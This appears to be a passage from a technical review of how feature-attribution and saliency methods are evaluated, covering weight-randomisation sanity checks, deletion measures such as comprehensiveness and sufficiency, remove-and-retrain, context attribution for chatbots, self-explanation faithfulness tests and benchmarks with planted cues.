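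The comparison had other problems. The readers did not agree much with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their highlights scored 0.16 for their own view of the suspect's guilt and 0.08 for the author's view. Kreiss and colleagues caution that this scale is a poor fit when people highlight only 15% of the text, but there was clearly no single human map for the models to match. The models also weren't very accurate. Without training on the highlights, their squared error was only about 5% to 13% lower than that of always predicting the average rating.

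### Randomising the weights

If a map shows what a model has learned, destroying what the model has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test maps that highlight pixels in images. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and made the map again. They repeated this for each layer down through the network until all its weights were random. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

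When the network's weights were randomized, maps from plain gradients changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map.

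The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but many scores changed sign. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost immediately, whereas the correlation between their sizes remained high. A map that shows only the size of each score would hide the changes in sign.

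The shape survives because both methods multiply a slope by the input. With a baseline of zero, a black pixel has a value of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore look like the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real relation between image and label to learn. The maps still traced the digits, and the researchers thought an analyst might mistake them for genuine explanations. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

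Passing this test proves little, because it only requires the map to change when the model's weights are randomised. A program that generated random scores, using the weights as the starting point for its random numbers, would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the claim that the map depends on the weights.

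A method can also fail the test even if it is accurate. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may therefore respond to the digit, and a trained network should too. The two maps can then be alike even if the method reports both networks correctly.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map would differ between a trained network and an untrained one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. By this standard, it passes the test. They still agree that a method is useless for explaining a model if its maps don't depend on the model, but they doubt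 that the test can do much to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, have a different objection, which is that the test rewards noise. One common measure of the similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, is the structural similarity index. For each patch of the image, it includes the factor

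$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the maps are identical, the factor is 1. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is close to 0 as long as the variances are large compared with $C$. Pure noise therefore gets an almost ideal result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

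A faithful map should also stay partly the same while some of the trained layers remain. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should have low scores whether the layers above are trained or random. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive. Suppose every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as every signal in another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly related to the original ones.

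Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test can contradict tests that alter the input. Guided Backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the weights. But when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image and measured the fall in the model's output, it clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. That rule seems right to me, but their argument about lower layers doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation maps persisted when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's point about the choice of images is the better defence in that case.

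### The same test on text

Text models give somewhat different results. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify sentences from film reviews, then randomised its layers from the top down. Once they had randomised the top layer, the integrated-gradients maps no longer resembled the originals, and the median similarity was close to zero.

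Their explanation is that a token has no brightness that could show through. Its score is a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, and with random weights the positive and negative terms tend to cancel. This is plausible, but the contrast between text and images also depends on the measure. They mainly used cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text and the structural similarity index for images. When they used rank correlation for images, that also fell to about zero after the first step. They also averaged over only ten texts.

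*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that attribution methods fail on text. When the methods were applied to an untrained model, their scores did better than random scores on a measure based on deleting words. I would not count this as a failure, because an untrained model still calculates its output from the words, so accurate scores for it should also beat random ones.

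The same paper reports that two models with different random starting weights behaved equivalently but had different maps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that objections of this kind depend on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful because the two hotel-review models give the same answers on reviews where the site name and the adjectives point to the same label, even though faithful maps of them would differ.

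The outcome can also depend on whether the method scores tokens or sentences. *More Than Words* (2021) measured how much the top-scoring quarter of each text overlapped between trained and untrained models. Lower overlap is better on this test. With SHAP, overlap was lower for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 comparisons, but with integrated gradients, sentences did worse than tokens.

### A map made without the model

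VISTA's maps look sensible but do not depend on the model, because the method never runs it. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a fast way to show how much each token contributes to a language model's predictions. Like VISTA, deletion and LIME need no access to the model's parameters, but they do run the model on altered texts.

Instead, VISTA looks up each word in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors, and represents it by a fixed list of 50 numbers. It adds these vectors to get one vector $E$ for the whole prompt. To "remove" word $k$, it subtracts that word's vector, which leaves $E_{-k}$. It then calculates three quantities:

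- The change in direction, $(1 - \cos\theta_k)/2$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $E$ and $E_{-k}$.
- The change in length, as a share of the length of $E$.
- A sum over the word's 50 numbers, with more weight on those whose sign is opposite to that of the corresponding number in $E$.

The importance score is the product of the three. A prompt therefore gets the same map whether it goes to GPT, Llama or a network with random weights. VISTA fails the weight-randomisation test by construction, and the choice of task or similarity measure cannot explain this failure. Word order does not affect the scores either, so each word gets the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

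For the prompt "The AI system processes natural language effectively", Ahmed and colleagues give "AI" the highest score, 10.60, followed by "processes" with 6.94, while "The" gets 0.0018. Most readers would probably find this ranking reasonable. VISTA also filters out common words with little meaning, which makes its maps look even more sensible.

The numbers in the example can't come from the formulas, however. Each of the seven words is missing from one of the shortened vectors and present in the other six, so the seven shortened vectors add up to $6E$. It follows that

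$$\sum_{k=1}^{7} \frac{\lVert E_{-k} \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert} \cos\theta_k = 6$$

Given the direction and length scores in the example, this sum can be at most about 0.3. These scores are not evidence that the method works, whatever produced them.

Ahmed and colleagues report no experiment that compares the scores with a language model's outputs. They propose a second model that predicts each word's rank from its three quantities and its position in the prompt. But they train it on ranks derived from VISTA's own scores, so it can only learn to reproduce them. They acknowledge that GloVe vectors ignore context and that the method doesn't model interactions between words, but they don't list as a limitation that the method leaves out the language model.

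The words VISTA highlights may still matter to a language model in many cases, since nouns and verbs usually affect an answer more than "the" does. Testing this would require deleting the highlighted words from the prompt and seeing how the model's answer changes.

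## Testing scores by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the deletion test into two widely used measures. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews and questions about Wikipedia passages, in which people marked the text that supports each label. The two measures ignore these marks. They use only the probability that the model gives its predicted label $y$, before and after someone deletes part of the text $x$. If $r$ is the set of highlighted tokens and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the text without them, then

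$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus r})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the highlighted tokens. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when the model receives only the highlighted tokens, so a low value is good, despite the name.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.98 that "The room was dirty and the staff were rude" is negative. Deleting "rude" lowers the probability to 0.90, deleting "dirty" lowers it to 0.84, and deleting both lowers it to 0.50. Deleting any of the other seven words has no effect. The table gives both measures for three maps that each highlight two words, and the average over all 36 possible pairs of words.

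| Highlighted pair | Probability without the pair | Comprehensiveness | Probability with the pair alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dirty", "rude" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| "dirty", "room" | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| "room", "staff" | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| average of all pairs | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Picking words at random would score 0.06 and 0.32 on average, so a method should beat those values. The scores also depend on how many words are highlighted, because deleting half of a text usually affects the model's output more than deleting one word. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

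For a model based on BERT that classified film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME did much better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. On pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one follows from the other, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well the scores matched the words people had marked. On three of the seven datasets, ranking LIME, gradients and attention weights by agreement with people gave the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness.

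A model may use the highlighted words even if their comprehensiveness is low, because other words may provide the same information.

### Texts unlike the training data

A classifier trained on whole hotel reviews may never have received a text like "dirty rude." If its confidence falls, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be with photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each picture with a constant colour. A network that classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly got 0.5% of the damaged ones right. But new networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was still there, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

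Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the model's confidence stays high with nothing meaningful left in the input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word of an input, as measured by gradients, and stopped before the model's answer changed. They also tried removing other words with low scores, to find the shortest possible inputs. They shortened only the question in two tasks, answering questions about a paragraph and about a picture, and only the second sentence in a third, deciding how two sentences are related.

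Deleting words reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the examples, confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The shortened versions were made so that the model's answers stayed correct, but people did far worse on most of them.

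| Task | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs: second follows from first | 1.50 for all pairs | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs: neutral | 1.50 for all pairs | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 1.50 for all pairs | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

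The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the first row, where they measure the overlap between the given answer and the correct one. When Feng and colleagues asked people to choose between a shortened input and one of the same length made by deleting random words, people chose each about half the time on most of the tasks.

These results are a problem for the sufficiency measure. Few readers would accept "did" as the reason for the answer, yet a map that highlights only "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. That is better than the score of zero for a map whose words preserve the model's confidence exactly.

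Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the maps. In one example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave both teams' practice grounds. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score in the question, and removing it hardly changed the model's confidence. A map that leaves "Broncos" uncoloured is therefore correct, and it shows that the model does not use the question properly. But deleting one word at a time can't reveal faults that appear only after several words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed.

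The shortened inputs may also contain more evidence than people can see. Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentence pairs to a model of a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which random quirks of one model would not explain. Feng and colleagues mention that the second sentences in this dataset contain cues that let a model guess the label without the first sentence, so both models might have learned to use a leftover word such as "dancing" as a shortcut.

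### What a blank should mean

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but they reject the usual reason for it. They argue that if someone deletes a word and a trained model's confidence falls, the deletion clearly caused the fall, because nothing else changed. The model would have reacted differently if it had been trained differently, but it would then have been a different model.

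They object instead that people misinterpret the map because they expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and then scores a word by replacing it with a blank token. Every score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the blank. The blank never appeared in this training, so the data didn't determine the model's output for it. That output depends on things like the random numbers training started with, so two models trained on the same data could have different maps by chance.

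The way words are removed affects a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. The best two ways were to use BERT's own mask token and to block the model from drawing on the removed positions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting embeddings to zero as the baseline for text, but on film reviews this gave BERT an accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token did. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens as the baseline when they computed integrated gradients.

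### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. A researcher scores every part of every training and test input, replaces the top-scoring share of each input with a constant, and trains new models from scratch on the altered data. If the scores are good, the new models should be much less accurate than models trained after random deletions.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than random scores, whether 10% or 90% of the pixels were removed. Two methods did far better than random. Both score 15 noisy copies of the picture, then one averages the squared scores and the other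 takes their variance.

These results concern networks trained after the maps were made. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a large fall in accuracy after retraining makes it very likely that the removed parts were informative to the original model. A small fall is less conclusive, since the new model may have found the same information elsewhere, for instance in "rude" after "dirty" was deleted.

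Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two questions with artificial data. Each example consists of 16 numbers, of which only four carry information about the label. They ranked the other twelve as most important, which they consider the worst possible ranking. When they deleted the twelve without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began deleting the informative numbers. They conclude that the result with retraining is the correct one.

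However, all 16 numbers share a source of noise. A linear model fitted to them will generally use the twelve to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore depends on the twelve, and deleting them spoils its predictions. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative numbers with each other. So the test without retraining correctly showed what the original model used, and ROAR correctly showed which numbers the task requires.

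Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. Their version masks some tokens, retrains the model, calculates new scores for the masked texts, and then masks more. If "rude" becomes important only once "dirty" is masked, the second round of scores can show it. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets with RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and an older kind of network. Which methods were faithful depended on both the model and the task, so a good result for one classifier doesn't show that a method is faithful in general.

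Retraining also takes computing time, and Madsen and colleagues later pointed out that it can leak the correct label. Importance scores are calculated for a particular label, so the positions of the gaps may reveal that label to the new model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. This could affect the results of Hooker and colleagues, whose best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can probably fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels more easily than it can recover a missing object, regardless of which pixels the original network used.

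### Training on texts with gaps

Another remedy is to also train the model being explained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text, with the same label, keeping only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. The model learned to predict the label as well as the remaining words allowed. Its accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while its accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing a word almost disappeared.

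Training models on incomplete texts also changed the deletion measures. One method Hase and colleagues tested tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best value. On sentence pairs, this search reached a sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary models, which means the chosen words alone made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. For the models trained on incomplete texts, sufficiency averaged 15.4 points. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the training lowered the search's comprehensiveness from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Ordinary models looked easier to explain because the search could more easily find odd fragments that pushed their confidence towards 0 or 1.

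Even this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both used about 1,000 runs. Hase and colleagues designed a more careful search, which scored best. But that search maximises the measure it is scored on, so its high score is not independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the training to every degree of masking. Half of the texts in each training batch stay complete, and the rest lose a random share of their tokens, anywhere from none to all. Before trusting a deletion test, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on the masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked texts. This can reveal that a map produces unfamiliar inputs, but they acknowledge that it can't prove the inputs are familiar. They then mask the highest-scoring tokens in steps,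 recalculating the scores at each step, and count a map as faithful only if accuracy falls below its level under random masking.

In tests of nine scoring methods on 16 datasets, those that mask tokens were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This makes sense because both the scores and the test rely on masking tokens, which the model has learned to handle. Unlike ROAR, the procedure tests the model that people will use, but it can't be applied to a finished model without changing that model.

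Training on fragments also requires deciding what the model should learn from them. Hase and colleagues train a model to make its best guess from a fragment. Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be as unsure as possible on the fragments that their own procedure had found. The procedure could then shorten questions about a paragraph only to 4.97 words on average, instead of 2.27, and the human score on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Accuracy on the full questions did not suffer. Models trained in these two ways could react differently to "dirty rude" and so produce different maps, even though this kind of text would be familiar to both.

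### Two conditions for faithfulness

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues call the two conditions in their definition of faithfulness agreement and validity. Agreement limits how far the predicted effect of a change may be from the measured one:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change predicted from the scores alone, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. The test is valid only if the model has been trained on inputs changed in this way or otherwise explicitly prepared for them.

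The leave-one-out scores for the hotel review are 0.14 for "dirty" and 0.08 for "rude". Each score is exactly how much the probability drops when that word alone is deleted. Adding them predicts a drop of 0.22 for deleting both words, but the actual drop is 0.48. With a tolerance of 0.1, the map is therefore faithful for single deletions but not for the pair. If the output is instead the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scores are 2.20 and 1.69, and their sum of 3.89 is exactly the drop for the pair, so a claim that a map is faithful has to specify both the output and the permitted changes.

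Neither condition guarantees the other. The OR model, which outputs 1 if either of two tokens is present, might have been trained on every combination of tokens. Deletion would then be valid, but both leave-one-out scores would still be 0, wrongly predicting that deleting both tokens has no effect.

Validity is the more debatable condition. Under it, a map could perfectly predict the effect of every deletion and still count as unfaithful because the model was never trained on text with missing words. That seems reasonable to someone who wants to know what the model learned from its data, for the reason Hase and colleagues give. But agreement is enough for someone who only wants to know how a finished system will respond to an incomplete prompt.

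The definition also suits Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters made by Guide Labs, the company behind the definition. Guide Labs trained the model to fill in masked tokens, so it has already learned to process masks as missing information. The company reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training a model of this size on masked text is therefore possible, but that training alone does not make the scores accurate.

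### Deleting parts of a long prompt

People often want to explain a model that they can't retrain. When a chatbot answers from several documents, for example, a user may want to know which passages a particular sentence came from. *ContextCite* (2024) addresses this case. It divides the context, meaning the documents supplied with the question, into pieces called sources, and deletes random selections of them. After each deletion, it calculates how probable the original sentence would now be, without generating a new answer.

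With $m$ such deletions, let $v_j$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which sources remained in the $j$-th, and let $f(v_j)$ be the probability of the sentence, on a logarithmic scale. ContextCite fits a linear formula:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance score of source $i$, and $b$ is the prediction with no sources. The last term, whose strength is $\lambda$, pushes weights towards exactly zero. The method is essentially LIME applied to passages. An ordinary linear fit would need more deletions than there are sources, but with the penalty, fewer are enough if only a handful of sources matter.

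To check whether that is realistic, ContextCite used Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 examples from a set of news articles and 1,000 from a set of factual questions. It counted a source as relevant if deleting it alone changed the probability of a sentence in the answer by at least a factor of two. Few sources were relevant, so a small number of deletions was enough for a close fit. The relevance criterion misses a source if another source repeats its content.

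The linear datamodeling score measures how well such scores predict the effects of further deletions. To compute it, researchers make new random deletions. For each one, they record the probability of the sentence and add up the importance scores of the sources that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded probabilities. It is 1 if both put the deletions in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

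The three toy models that share a map, with 1/2 for each token, are simple enough to calculate by hand.

| Tokens present | Predicted by the map | OR | AND | One half per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| second only | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear datamodeling score | | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 |

The score correctly shows that the map fits the third model best, but it can't show that the map goes wrong in opposite ways for the other two. Because the score depends only on the order, it would also stay the same if every importance score were ten times too large, even though the predictions would then badly fail the agreement condition. The score also gives *ContextCite* an advantage over methods such as leave-one-out, because ContextCite fits its weights to the same kind of random deletion that the test uses.

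Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text, which is probably closer to a language model's training data than text with scattered gaps, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small model to identify which of a chatbot's prompts and answers belong together. They then use it to train a second model that picks out the influential sentences. Once trained, the second model works without further answers from the chatbot.

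Rezaee and colleagues recognise that shortened prompts may differ from those the small model was trained on. They can periodically send shortened prompts to the chatbot and train the small model further on the answers. This should bring the small model closer to the chatbot's behaviour, but if the chatbot responds erratically to shortened prompts, the small model will learn those erratic responses. Rezaee and colleagues also describe their scores as observational, not causal, so a sentence that the scores highlight still needs a deletion test.

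### Asking the model which words mattered

A chatbot can also generate its own list of important words, but that list is new text and may not come from the calculation that produced the original answer. Researchers can still test the list by deleting those words, as they can with any other highlight map.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models to list the words needed to determine the sentiment of a film review. They replaced those words with a marker for redacted text and asked for the sentiment again in a new conversation, so the earlier request could not influence the answer. The instructions mentioned that words might be missing and allowed the answer "unknown". They counted a model's list as faithful if the model could no longer classify the review. They also asked models to redact the important words themselves,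 or to edit the text so that the answer would change. They used only examples that the model had first classified correctly.

Results for models of that time varied by model and task. The word lists from Llama 2 70B passed on two tasks, one about simple stories and one about whether a statement follows from a text. They failed on film reviews, where Llama 2 did better at editing the text. For the same reviews, listing words worked best for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not generally trust such explanations.

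The check resembles comprehensiveness without a limit on the number of words, so a model could pass by redacting the whole review. Madsen and colleagues did not observe a model doing this, but a list with many unnecessary words would also pass. A failure is hard to interpret too, because a different prompt might have produced a better list.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the model has any access to its own workings. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by imitating people well in both steps. If it classifies reviews much as a person would and lists the words a person would list, deleting those words will usually remove the evidence it used. Such a list is accurate for ordinary reviews but would probably be wrong for a model that had learned a shortcut, which is the case where readers most need an accurate list.

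Researchers still use this check. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to lists, redactions and edits. The newest comparison, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), covers only edits. Across models of different sizes from several families, it finds that larger models are much more likely to write an edit that changes their own answer, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. The larger models' edits also overlap more with the words people had marked as evidence.

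The two improvements together are encouraging, but we would also expect them if larger models were simply better at imitating human judgements. An edit also gives weaker evidence than a deletion of how the original words affected the answer. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree, then changed the degree to computer science. It accepted the edited application in a new conversation, so a computer science degree was enough to change the answer. Testing whether the word "biology" had counted against the applicant would require removing it without adding a better qualification.

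## Tests in which the important words are known

Researchers usually don't know which words a model relies on, so they have no correct answer to check an attribution method against. They can create one by planting a cue in the training data that determines the label. After checking that the trained model relies on the cue, they see whether the method gives it the highest score. If the cue ranks low, the method's highlighting is wrong about this model, even if it looks sensible.

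Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show why such a check is necessary. They applied four common methods to one sentence from a film review, which a BERT classifier had labelled. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it a middling score, and the other two gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to actors' names could not have confirmed or ruled that out from these scores.

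### Planting a cue in film reviews

Their test has five steps:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy random texts from the dataset, insert the tokens at random places, and set each label by the rule, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the original data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
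4. Give both models new texts that all contain the cue. The model trained on the mixed data should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens of these texts with each attribution method and count how many of the planted tokens come out on top.

Bastings and colleagues used three rules. In the first, token A means a negative label and token B a positive one. In the second, A and B have these meanings only if a third token, C, is also present. In the third, the label depends on whether A or B comes first. Real shortcuts can also span several tokens. Other researchers had found that film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and "3" alone would not reveal the label.

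The fourth step works like a randomised experiment because the rule sets the label without regard to the rest of the text, so only the cue predicts it. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the texts containing a cue right, and models trained on the original data got 50%. But in about half of these texts, the planted label would match the review's original label, so the review's own words might have contributed to the answer. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

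They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Besides three familiar methods, they tested the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes for all the numbers in a token's embedding. The table gives precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method put at the top of its ranking, averaged over the three datasets. The scores for integrated gradients use the baseline that worked best for each network.

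| Network | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
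| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is clearly the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A method would get a precision of about 0.5 on a two-token cue if it always found one token and missed the other. For the LSTM's ordered pairs in Wikipedia comments, finding both tokens required going an average of 13 tokens down the ranking.

Finding a one-token cue is also weak evidence that a method will find slightly harder ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token in every long film review, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue required a second token.

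Settings that users seldom report mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's slopes instead of taking their length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel. For a single token in long reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zero embeddings and 0.28 with padding. LIME's precision on ordered pairs in the same reviews rose from 0.44 with 100 damaged texts to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly rose further with 3,000. These differences are large, but each result comes from a single trained model, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

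Gradient length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against an answer. The test does not penalise this drawback.

### Leaving the model no alternative

A planted cue is a fair test only if the model has to use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) does not ensure this. The 2019 benchmark uses pictures that combine an object with a background, and it treats high scores as correct for an object that predicts the background label. But the background itself predicts the label perfectly, so a model could ignore the object, and a correct method would then give the object a low score.

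Their own remedy is to spoil the original evidence. In a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then add a cue that matches the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, it can only guess. If a model then gets 97% of 1,000 test examples right, luck is not a realistic explanation.

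A model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can correctly answer "negative" because the top edge is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a score as correct if it falls anywhere a cue could have been.

In one experiment on text, researchers randomly labelled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention learned to classify these reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. Weight on another word may pass on what an article contributed, because the LSTM's internal state at each position also carries information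 from neighbouring words. Even so, someone using the attention weights to find the important words would have missed the articles.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two designs of rationale model, a type of model that first selects some words and then classifies the text from those words alone. Both designs selected the articles almost perfectly. When the researchers made the test harder by letting the articles in only one half of each review depend on the label, one design often selected irrelevant articles and missed relevant ones. So a rationale model may ignore some of the words it selects, although it cannot use any others.

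Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and three other attribution methods only on photographs of birds. SHAP did best, but on average it gave only 69% of the total score to the regions where nearly all of it belonged, which covered 40% of the image. The maps also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Before explaining a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training one that must use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it.

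### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests know what to look for, but an engineer inspecting a hospital's model may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the cue is unknown in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

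To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

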